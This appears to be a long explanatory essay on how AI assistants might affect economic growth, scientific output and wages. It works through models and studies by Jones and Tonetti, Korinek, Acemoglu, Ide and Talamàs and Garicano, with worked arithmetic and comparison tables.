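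These figures come from a version dated March 29, 2026. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give slightly faster results. Growth in the slow case eventually reaches 3.0 percent before the paths diverge, and growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. Jones's February slides included only a slow case. The results for the next few decades have changed a good deal within a few months, mostly because Jones and Tonetti added a second set of assumptions.

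### If only people did the research

Neither simulation matches the assistant scenario, because in both a single process automates ordinary work and research together. Researchers in the model use part of the economy's general output, so anything that makes goods cheaper makes ideas cheaper too. In reality, goods could become cheaper without ideas doing so. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but "we humans must still decide what matrix to invert".

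The model's equations give a rough idea of what would happen if they did. Let Φ be the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research input rises by 1 percent, and let n be population growth. If people always keep a few tasks but the share of tasks they keep shrinks towards zero, long-run growth g in income per person is Φ times the growth of research input.

If firms buy research out of general output, research input grows as fast as total output, at g + n. Then g = Φ(g + n), which gives

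g = Φn/(1 − Φ)

If research consists only of people's time and a constant share of the population does it, research input grows at n instead, and

g = Φn

Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1 percent a year. In their slow case Φ is 0.95, so growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year with automated research and 0.95 percent without it. In their fast case Φ is about 2.06, so growth explodes with automated research and settles at about 2.1 percent a year without it.

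In this model, assistants that automated more and more ordinary work but no research would produce no lasting acceleration in growth, because if a few essential tasks always need people, lasting growth has to come from new ideas. The previous section reached a different conclusion for machines that replace all labour, because those machines can multiply without more people or new ideas.

The calculation overstates the difference somewhat. Human researchers use computers and laboratories, which automation makes cheaper, and people who lose office jobs could become researchers. Either change would speed up growth for a time. The formula also applies only in the very long run, and the slow simulation shows that little may change before then, even with automated research.

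### Objections to the simulations

Dominic Coey argued in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that the model contains little that is specific to AI. Coey was responding to an earlier version, in which output was about 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100.

One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to work on bottlenecks. If care homes cannot find enough night staff, for example, an inventor can make a lot of money from a machine that helps. This incentive would weaken the limit even in the assistant scenario, since human inventors also respond to high prices. It would not help with tasks that nobody knows how to automate, however profitable automating them would be.

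Coey also notes that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up its own development. The model assumes that research will be as hard in the future as in the past, although AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier work. Both are serious objections to using the model as a general forecast, but they matter less for the assistant scenario, which assumes that AI contributes little to research.

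Another suggestion is to add digital workers to the model. These are a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI and can do the same tasks as people. They would speed up growth only if they could do the tasks that other machines cannot, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task if they are productive enough. Screen-based assistants could do only some of the tasks that other machines cannot.

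Coey's last objection applies best to AI assistants. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, so a better machine never makes a person better at the tasks people still do. A nurse with an AI that writes up notes and flags dangerous drug combinations may look after more patients. Jones and Tonetti would count note-taking and checking drugs as separate, automated tasks, which leaves the nurse more time for the rest. This account works if the job divides neatly into parts, but less well if the AI's advice improves the nurse's own judgement at the bedside. The remaining weak links would then get stronger too, and the limit on the gain would rise.

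In July 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor disputed the newer result of 13 percent growth by 2040, predicting at least 30 percent by then. It accepts that weak links exist but predicts that human labour will soon stop being one, because robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. The blog expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of their examples that economic growth requires.

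The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor bases its forecast on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete and the view that robots now need mainly more data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor also notes that the paper's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the slow simulation, but AI's fast progress on computer tasks is weak evidence about how soon factories could build hundreds of millions of capable robots.

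The blog adds that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because land and energy would still be scarce, and in the previous section's example the elasticity largely decided how far growth could go. But the blog is right that, for growth before 2040, the arrival of capable robots would matter far more than the exact value of σ. Jones and Tonetti do not appear to have replied to either critique. Their fast simulation, which appeared after Coey's post, partly addresses the critiques by showing how much the result would change if machines improved faster.

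### Forecasts for the next few years

Some economists have forecast AI's effect over shorter periods, rather than its effect on long-run growth. As Jones and Tonetti report, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated about 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise TFP by less than 1 percent under Acemoglu's estimate and by about 7 percent under theirs.

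Acemoglu's method adds up the savings on existing tasks, weighting each task by its share of the economy, and does not count discoveries. For example, if AI cuts the cost of tasks worth 5 percent of GDP by a fifth, TFP rises by about 1 percent. Aghion and Bunel reach their higher estimate of 0.7 points by changing the inputs to this calculation, not by adding a research boom, so it could be right even if AI never discovered anything.

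Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it contributes little by 2030. Besides the extreme scenario described earlier, they consider a "modest" and a "substantial" one. In the modest scenario, AI performs 4 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030 and GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 12 percent of tasks, GDP is 8.3 percent higher, and growth reaches 5.4 percent a year.

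They assume that the country spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so if AI raises GDP by 5 percent, research spending also rises by 5 percent. The stock of ideas then grows at most a twentieth faster, for instance by 1.05 percent a year instead of 1.00 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the additional research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and most of that increase would take decades.

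| Forecast | Economic effect | Role of research |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year on TFP growth for a decade | None |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 0.7 points a year on TFP growth for a decade | None |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 | 0.07% more ideas |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 | 0.20% more ideas |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32.4% higher in 2030 | 0.61% more ideas |
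| Jones and Tonetti, slow | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Automated along with other work |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | Explosive growth before 2060 | Automated along with other work |

If AI made no discoveries, the forecasts by Korinek and colleagues would hardly change. But they call their estimate for research a likely lower bound, because new ideas do not lead to further automation in their model. The extreme scenario also assumes the improvement in AI noted earlier, which might require AI researchers.

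The extreme scenario also shows why output can rise by more than the free-task formula gives. AI performs 30 percent of the work that people did before, which had earned about 18 percent of national income. With σ at 0.5, making those tasks free would raise output by 22 percent. In the scenario their cost falls by only about half, yet GDP rises by 32 percent. The additional growth comes from people who change jobs and from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. Investors would have to finance and build that capital within a few years, which is one of the scenario's boldest assumptions.

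Americans are divided over whether AI will make discoveries. Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 adults in August 2026. Of those surveyed, 58 percent expected AI to be able to build a working software product as well as a skilled professional by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. Another 40 percent said it would never make one. The median answers about AI's abilities and use implied a GDP gain close to that in the substantial scenario.

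Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that experts' forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. This is what we would expect if experts mainly disagree about the value of σ, or something like it.

### Looking for weak links in practice

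Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI has changed it more than most other work. Before a company can release a program, somebody has to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If AI speeds up only the coding, the number of releases should rise less than the amount of code.

A gap of this kind would fit the theory, but we could not infer the elasticity from it. Suppose coding triples, nothing else changes, and releases rise by 30 percent. This would happen with σ at 0.3 if coding had made up about half the cost of a release, or with σ at 0.5 if it had made up about 35 percent. It would even happen with σ at one, where there are no weak links in the strict sense, if coding had made up about a quarter. All of these shares are plausible. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain much more than another.

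GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, consists of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Models have matched the experts on this test, but their effect on the economy has remained small.

Weak links can explain part of that difference. GDPval gives the AI a clear request and the files it needs. In an office, people spend much of their time finding out what the client wants, getting missing information and persuading colleagues to act on the result. If AI writes the brief in minutes but the lawyer still needs a week to get the facts from the client, the case does not end much sooner. Another explanation is slow adoption, which would apply even if AI could do all of these things.

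National productivity figures cannot yet show which of the two explanations is right. American productivity growth in 2025 was close to its long-run average. The economist Alex Imas at first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in studies of individual workers had not yet reached the national data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those data, Imas concluded that they were beginning to show signs of AI's effect. A single revision is weak evidence, because productivity varies from year to year for many reasons.

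The theory also predicts an effect too small to notice at this stage, whatever the elasticity. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, and that the gain per task was 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or roughly 35 to 57 percent. The formula in the previous section then implies that AI had raised TFP by a total of only 0.3 to 0.4 percent since 2024 (0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30 to 0.45). Ordinary fluctuations in productivity could easily hide an increase that small.

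Evidence from industries that use AI heavily could be more informative. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, customers should spend a shrinking share on work that AI makes cheap, such as routine code, and a growing share on work that still needs people, such as testing and security reviews. If tasks are easy to substitute, the share spent on AI's work should grow as its price falls.

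## Scientific output when people supply the ideas

A discovery takes many kinds of work, and an assistant that never had an important idea could still do much of it. How much faster discoveries would come depends on how long people take to do the rest, and on whether laboratories and reviewers can keep up.

### The steps of a research project

Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and guessed that 6 of them need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. The other 8 include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease. Three of the 6 are teaching, advising doctors and conferring with health departments, which contribute little to research directly. But the count classifies each task as a whole, even when an assistant could do part of it. One of the 8, for example, combines developing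 instruments with analysing data, and an assistant could do the analysis.

Dividing a project into steps makes the effect clearer. Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 working days, and an assistant below the frontier shortens it as follows.

| Step | Days without assistant | Days with assistant | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 4 | Study the most important papers |
| Choosing a question | 5 | 5 | Nearly everything |
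| Designing the study | 10 | 6 | Decide what would count as an answer |
| Coding | 12 | 2 | Say what the program should do |
| Running experiments | 28 | 26 | Handle samples, animals and equipment |
| Analysing | 15 | 5 | Interpret unclear results |
| Writing | 15 | 4 | Decide what to claim |
| Checking and reviewing | 5 | 8 | Check the assistant's work as well |
| Total | 100 | 60 | |

The numbers are invented, but the first column roughly matches the estimates in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers spend 28.6 percent of their research time gathering data, 27.6 percent analysing it and 16 percent writing.

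Scientists already use AI heavily for reading and writing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages.

AI can also do much of the coding. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that AI agents scored 77 to 81 percent on the test their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. But the agents wrote complicated code and did not clearly explain why they chose a particular analysis, which is why checking takes longer in the example.

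Assistants can do some of the checking themselves. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, though a discrepancy can be minor and leave the article's conclusion unchanged. For 923 articles, it also developed a further analysis that fitted the original goals. These analyses are modest additions close to existing knowledge, which assistants could plausibly make.

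Experiments are much harder to automate. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that automated laboratories can mostly do some chemistry experiments, but that work with animals is much harder.

People share the work of choosing a question with AI more than the table indicates. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring research directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

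### How much faster projects could go

If a project takes 60 days instead of 100, a researcher can complete 100/60, or 1.67, times as many. In general, removing a share s of a project's time multiplies output per researcher by at most

1/(1 − s)

Removing 40 percent therefore raises output by at most two-thirds. The gain is smaller if something else limits the number of projects. If the laboratory has room for only 20 percent more experiments, each researcher completes 20 percent more projects and has 28 of every 100 days free. If journals cannot find more reviewers, the additional papers wait for review.

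Researchers could exceed this maximum only by changing how they work, for example by reanalysing old data instead of collecting new data. If the 40 days were made up of entire tasks that no longer took researchers any time, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were 0.5, the weak-links formula would give 2.8 times the original output.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Benjamin Jones's 2025 working paper on AI in research and development finds that AI is more valuable when it helps with many tasks than when it is superhuman at a few. In the example, output would rise by 18 percent with an AI that did all the analysis instantly and nothing else, but by 50 percent with an assistant that halved the time for every step except choosing the question and running experiments.

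Scientists seem to find a junior researcher more useful than a specialized AI tool. Fengli Xu, who studies AI's effects on research, sometimes asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their projects. Xu says in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that few hands go up, but that 80 to 90 percent say yes when offered a junior PhD student instead.

Benjamin Jones also co-led the Anthropic study, which estimates how much research AI could take over. According to a Chinese news article, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the study found that AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the hours researchers spend on a new study, with a median of 38 percent. By the formula, taking over the median share would raise output by about 61 percent. In the study's own scenarios, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI, and rises 15-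 or 16-fold if AI does every step that is not physical. The second scenario does not apply to the assistants, because it has AI choose the research questions, which they leave to people. The study presents these figures as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

Assistants could also speed up research by doing researchers' other work. The Korean summary reports an estimate that teaching, reviewing other people's work and similar duties take 63.4 percent of researchers' time, leaving 36.6 percent for research. If assistants handled half of those duties and researchers spent all the saved time on research, their research time would rise by 87 percent. If projects also took 40 percent less time, output would roughly triple. This is an upper limit, since a university might use the savings to teach more students or employ fewer staff. The time estimates are rough because a language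 model helped produce them.

### From research effort to new ideas

Economists use an idea production function to describe how research effort becomes new knowledge. A common version is

growth rate of ideas = δ × R / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The work of Bloom and colleagues implies a β of about 3 for the American economy. At that value, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research effort.

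This formula does not require AI to discover anything. If assistants allow researchers to complete two-thirds more projects, R rises by two-thirds, and the growth rate of ideas at first rises by the same proportion. Suppose that TFP measures the stock of ideas, and that research effort would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year, just enough to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year. With assistants, TFP growth jumps to 1.67 percent, then declines because the easier ideas run out sooner. After 20 years, growth is about 1.3 percent, and TFP is 9 percent higher than it would have been without assistants. In the very long run, growth returns to 1 percent, with TFP 19 percent higher. The gain in output per worker is larger, about a third, because firms also invest more.

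So a one-time saving of researchers' time raises the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate, and the full rise takes decades. To raise the growth rate, assistants would have to keep taking over more of the work. If the human time each project needs fell by 3 percent every year, research effort would grow by about 6 percent a year instead of 3, and TFP by about 2 percent instead of 1. This faster growth would end once people were doing only the steps that assistants cannot do.

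In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat both production and research as sets of tasks that machines can take over. As Bazzichi and colleagues summarise it, growth could in principle become explosive if AI replaced people in generating ideas, but weak links hold it back. Benjamin Jones's 2025 paper makes the same point about steps within research. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. That condition would not hold in the assistant scenario, because automation stops before the most important research decisions.

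### The burden of knowledge

Ideas become harder to find partly because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". Researchers can respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. All three have drawbacks. Long training shortens careers, for example, and a narrow specialist may never see that another field has already solved a similar problem.

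Assistants might shorten the time scientists need to reach the research frontier. A student could ask one to explain a difficult proof in several ways, or to list the results needed to understand a new paper. For a scientist who would otherwise train until 30 and do research until 65, reaching the frontier at 27 would add three years to a 35-year research career, or about 9 percent. An experienced researcher who moved to a new field could save time too. A small team could also ask an assistant about a neighbouring field instead of recruiting a specialist.

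Cutting training by three years would happen only once, so it would raise the level of TFP but not its long-run growth rate. If assistants also stopped training from getting longer as knowledge grew, β would fall. In the earlier example, a fall in β from 3 to 2.5 would raise long-run TFP growth from 1 percent a year to 1.2 percent.

Direct evidence of either effect is still limited. The gain also depends on what researchers need their training for. If they mainly need it to find and understand known results, an assistant can save them a lot of time. But if years of working through old problems also teach them which new ones are promising, shorter training could produce people who know the field but have worse ideas.

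### Saved hours and growing backlogs

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, and put most of that time back into research.

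Scientists spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saved seven hours in a 40-hour week could do about 21 percent more work, or about 15 percent more if a quarter of the saved time went on checking.

About 44 percent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the previous two years. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent. We would expect this if AI speeds up the early steps of research more than the later ones. These results also fit a prediction in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* that the number of experiments people can run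 would probably be the main limit on automating research into chips, robotics and medicine.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates and has no control group. Its participants came from online panels, which may have attracted scientists who use AI more than most. The average of seven hours may therefore be too high for scientists in general.

A longer list of hypotheses is useful if it lets a laboratory choose better ones. If one experiment in ten succeeds instead of one in twenty, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment. Bazzichi and colleagues cite models of research in which AI raises the success rate by ranking molecules or materials before costly tests. But an assistant without research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, might add hypotheses without helping people choose among them. People would then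 have more hypotheses to sort through and would make few extra discoveries.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Software companies already have a similar problem. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but code reviews took longer and more of the code needed revising, so the gain did not fully reach the firms' output. Scientific papers may be even harder to review, because a reviewer often cannot rerun the experiment.

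### More projects, but not yet more papers

The best evidence on how assistants affect research output comes from Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), a randomised trial of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026), the researchers recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada and set aside 248 who already used coding agents. They gave 400 of the other 960, chosen at random, two months of free access and used the remaining 560 as a control group.

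After six months, the group with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects. It had submitted or posted an estimated 3.5 percent more papers, but the confidence interval ran from 6.4 percent fewer to 14.5 percent more. The result is therefore consistent with no increase in papers, or with a percentage increase as large as the one in projects. An AI grader found no difference in the papers' quality.

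Social science projects often take years, so some of the extra projects may still become papers after the six months measured. The trial also measured the effect of offering access, which is smaller than the effect of using the tool, because many people in the control group used AI anyway and some of those offered access did not. For data cleaning, 34 percent of those with access used AI, compared with 25 percent of the control group. The differences for analysis and robustness checks were similar. If access changed the habits of only about one researcher in ten, a 14 percent rise in projects across the whole group is surprisingly large.

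According to Faisal, the 248 early adopters started 24 percent more projects than non-users and posted 27 percent more papers, with higher quality scores. Longer practice with the tools may explain part of this. But the difference in papers was only 3.5 percent in the randomised comparison, which suggests that productive researchers are also more likely to adopt AI.

The same problem affects a much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. Bazzichi and colleagues report that in a later version, with papers from 1980 to 2025, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not. AI probably caused only part of that difference. Most of the period also came before chatbots, so the result is better evidence about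 specialised tools than about general assistants.

A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and materials scientists should not count as evidence, though writers still cite it. In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had done the work, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) carries an editor's note about the paper.

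### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Hao and colleagues also found that research using AI covered a narrower range of topics, by 4.63 percent in the later version. Bazzichi and colleagues mention two possible reasons. AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards subjects they already know well. Researchers with similar tools may also have the same ideas and duplicate one another's work. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a shift towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields.

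AlphaFold had the opposite effect on the choice of topics. A 2026 study by Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those whose structures were already known. AlphaFold supplied new information about neglected proteins, which made them easier to study. An assistant that knows only the existing literature has the most to offer on subjects people have already written a lot about, so it is more likely than an AI that makes discoveries to narrow the range of topics scientists study.

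Assistants could also make researchers' methods more alike. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. On four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent favoured. The specialists, who did not know this, followed the agent 86 percent of the time. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

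Suppose that many researchers use an agent with the same preferences, and that each independently follows it on 86 percent of decisions. About 55 percent of them would then make all four choices the agent prefers (0.86 to the fourth power), compared with about 6 percent if they chose at random. Agreement between studies would become weaker evidence, because it could come from a shared assistant rather than the data. The trial also casts doubt on the assumption that people in the assistant scenario would keep making the important judgements, since they might remain formally in charge but let the assistant decide.

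### Combining distant ideas

Assistants might also widen research by linking distant fields, as in the example of the Hubble algorithms. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude's help. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to steer the toolkit towards questions they cared about.

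Even if assistants made distant combinations easier, companies might not pursue them. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a company chooses how far apart the ideas it combines are. Distant combinations fail more often but lead to larger and more profitable advances when they succeed. A successful company has a temporary monopoly until a rival produces something better. AI helps with all combinations, proportionally more with distant ones, but it also helps rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner.

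Under some conditions, these two forces make companies more adventurous at first and less so later. When AI can do only a small share of research tasks, automating more of them encourages distant combinations. Beyond a certain share, the threat from rivals matters more, and companies turn to smaller, safer advances. Knowledge may still grow faster because these advances come more often, but growth can slow if companies become cautious quickly enough. When each innovation adds less than a certain amount to knowledge, society would gain if companies aimed further than they choose to, which would be a reason for governments to fund more adventurous research.

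The model probably underestimates bottlenecks. It combines the tasks that AI does with those that people do as

research effort = (AI's work/α)^α × (people's work/(1 − α))^(1−α)

where α is the share of tasks that AI does. The elasticity of substitution is therefore one. With α at 0.4, ten times as much AI work would raise research effort 2.5-fold, even with no more people. In the biologist's project, where each step is essential, extra AI work would achieve nothing once the assistant had finished its part. If laboratories limit the pace of discovery, rivals will catch up more slowly than the model predicts, and companies may stay adventurous for longer.

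## Wages when AI knows less than the best experts

If AI assistants can do most skilled work but cannot match the best experts, those experts' knowledge becomes scarcer relative to everything else, which should raise their pay. The effect on everyone else's pay depends on whether the AI can do a job alone or only advise the person who does it.

### Workers and solvers

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study this question with a model of professional work. Each person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems that the person can solve alone. A worker spends one unit of time on one problem, such as drafting a contract or handling a complaint, and produces one unit of output if the problem gets solved. A worker who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. Each request takes up h units of the solver's time, whether or not the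 solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support

n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers with knowledge z, because each of them needs help with a share 1 − z of problems.

If h is 0.1, a solver can answer ten requests. Twenty workers who solve half their problems make ten requests, so one solver can help them all.

If knowledge is also spread evenly across the population, from people who can solve nothing to people who can solve everything, about 95 percent of people in the model are workers and the top 5 percent are solvers. The least knowledgeable person earns 0.85 and the most knowledgeable earns 1.94. The gap is small because a few solvers can help everyone, and they need workers to bring them problems.

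### Fifty agents for each expert

The next step is to add autonomous AI that solves 80 percent of problems, more than the average person but fewer than the best. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so some AI agents work without human help. Such an agent produces 0.8 on average, and competition also sets its rental price at 0.8.

A human solver can support 50 of these agents. They solve 40 problems and pass on ten. After paying the rent, an expert with knowledge z earns

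50 × (z − 0.8)

An expert who can solve 95 percent of problems earns 7.5, compared with about 1 before AI. Someone who can solve everything earns 10.

The expert still answers only ten requests, and they are harder than before. The expert could solve nine of every ten problems that average workers couldn't, but can solve only 7.5 of every ten that the AI can't. The expert's pay still rises because the expert now keeps everything that these answers add. Human workers were scarce, so experts had to pay them far more than they could have produced alone. AI agents are plentiful and cost only what they produce alone.

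The AI lowers pay for most other people. Someone who solves 80 percent of problems, as the AI does, is a perfect substitute for an agent, so that person's pay falls from 0.96 to 0.80. People who know less also lose the help of the best experts, who now help AI agents instead. In this example about 81 percent of people earn less, even though total pay rises by 73 percent. The table gives pay at different levels of knowledge, calculated from the model's equations.

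| Problems the person can solve | No AI | Autonomous AI, solves 80% | Autonomous AI, solves 90% | Non-autonomous AI, solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| All | 1.94 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1.70 |

Experts earn the most when the AI's ability stays well below theirs. The expert who solves 95 percent earns 7.5 if the AI solves 80 percent, 5 if it solves 90 percent and only 1.7 if it solves 94 percent. For most experts, the large gains in the assistant scenario would shrink as AI approached their level, long before it overtook them.

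Better AI benefits the least knowledgeable people, who can turn to it for help. But in this example, autonomous AI would have to solve about 95 percent of problems before the least knowledgeable person earned more than without any AI. A numerical version of the model in *当 AI 越来越聪明* (杨, 陈 and 姜, 2026) has a similar pattern, in which inequality may widen while AI is fairly basic, then widens more slowly once AI can give beginners good advice.

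### AI that can only advise

Non-autonomous AI cannot take on a problem by itself, either because it lacks the ability or because the law requires a person to do the job. It therefore does not compete with workers, and its advice is free because spare computing power has no other use in the model.

When AI solves 90 percent of problems, the least knowledgeable 27 percent of people rely on its advice, and their pay rises to 0.90. The best experts earn less because the AI competes with them as an adviser. If the AI solved only 80 percent, nobody would use it, since human solvers already give better help. This result partly reflects an assumption that workers can ask for help only once per problem, whereas in a real office someone could try the AI first and then go to an expert.

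Total output is higher with autonomous AI because firms can use it as an adviser and also put the spare agents to work. In the example, non-autonomous AI raises output by less than 1 percent, while autonomous AI of the same ability raises pay by 36 percent, not counting what the owners of the computers earn.

A government that required a person in every job would therefore give up output for equality. A country that did this alone might not gain much equality. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamas (2025) use a two-region version of the model and find that banning autonomous AI only in the emerging economy does little for lower-skilled workers and harms the most knowledgeable people there.

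The distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous AI may explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. When firms gave staff an AI adviser, beginners usually gained the most. But after ChatGPT appeared, job advertisements for low-level office roles fell while those for senior roles rose. Ide and Talamàs attribute the first result to non-autonomous AI and the second to firms treating AI as a basic co-worker. They also cite the discredited Toner-Rodgers paper, so the evidence that autonomous AI favours top experts is weaker than they suggest.

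### When computing power outruns the work

So far there has always been another problem for an idle agent to work on. Garicano examines what happens when computing power exceeds the supply of opportunities, meaning tasks that are ready to be done and that someone will pay for.

If the AI is autonomous, some AI agents have nothing to do and their rental price falls to zero. Opportunities become the scarce factor, and their owners collect what the AI can produce from them. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If the AI solved 80 percent of problems, that would be four-fifths of the population. People who know more than the AI keep working on the problems it cannot solve.

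If the AI is not autonomous, every task still needs a person, so human time is the scarce factor. Everyone has work, and all income goes to labour. Pay becomes more equal because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable adviser for free. Garicano gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and a year later AI beat radiologists on some tests. Yet demand for radiologists and their pay have reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to the difficulty of real cases and to legal liability, which both keep a person in charge.

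In the model, firms can also create new opportunities by paying a packaging cost to get a task ready for AI. If this cost is lower than the value the AI produces, firms keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again. Everyone can then find work, but it may pay very little. With AI that solves 80 percent of problems and a packaging cost of 0.3, an AI agent rents for 0.5, and the least knowledgeable person earns 0.45 instead of 0.72. At a packaging cost of 0.75, that person earns less than 0.05.

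### More than one kind of knowledge

Placing everyone on a single scale of knowledge is convenient but unrealistic. An assistant may know far more law than any lawyer and still misjudge what a client wants. A later paper, *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), divides each problem into two parts, with AI better than people at one and worse at the other.

Suppose that medical cases require both knowledge of research and skill in examining patients. The AI can handle the research part of 90 percent of cases and the examination part of 40 percent. For people the figures are 5 and 80 percent. If difficulty in one part is unrelated to difficulty in the other, the AI alone solves 36 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.4). A team that can combine the AI's research with the person's examination solves 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). When people help AI agents, their pay is

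(team's success − AI's success alone) / (h × (1 − AI's success alone))

With h at 0.1, pay is about 5.6. If the AI masters the research part completely, pay rises to 6.7. But if it improves from 40 to 60 percent at examinations, pay falls to 3.9, because the team solves no more cases than before and the AI needs less help.

The result can reverse if people and AI cannot combine partial answers and one of them must solve the whole case. People can complete only 4 percent of cases alone, so they earn more by taking on cases and asking the AI for help. The same improvement in examinations then raises their pay from 0.35 to 0.50, because the AI gives them more complete answers.

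Ide and Talamàs point out that existing studies of human–AI teams do not distinguish between these two kinds of cooperation. Much professional work seems closer to the first, since a lawyer can combine an AI's reading of a statute with personal knowledge of the client. If so, people in the assistant scenario would benefit as AI improved at what it already does well and lose as it caught up in judgement or research taste. In this version everyone has the same knowledge, so it cannot be used to study the gap between experts and others.

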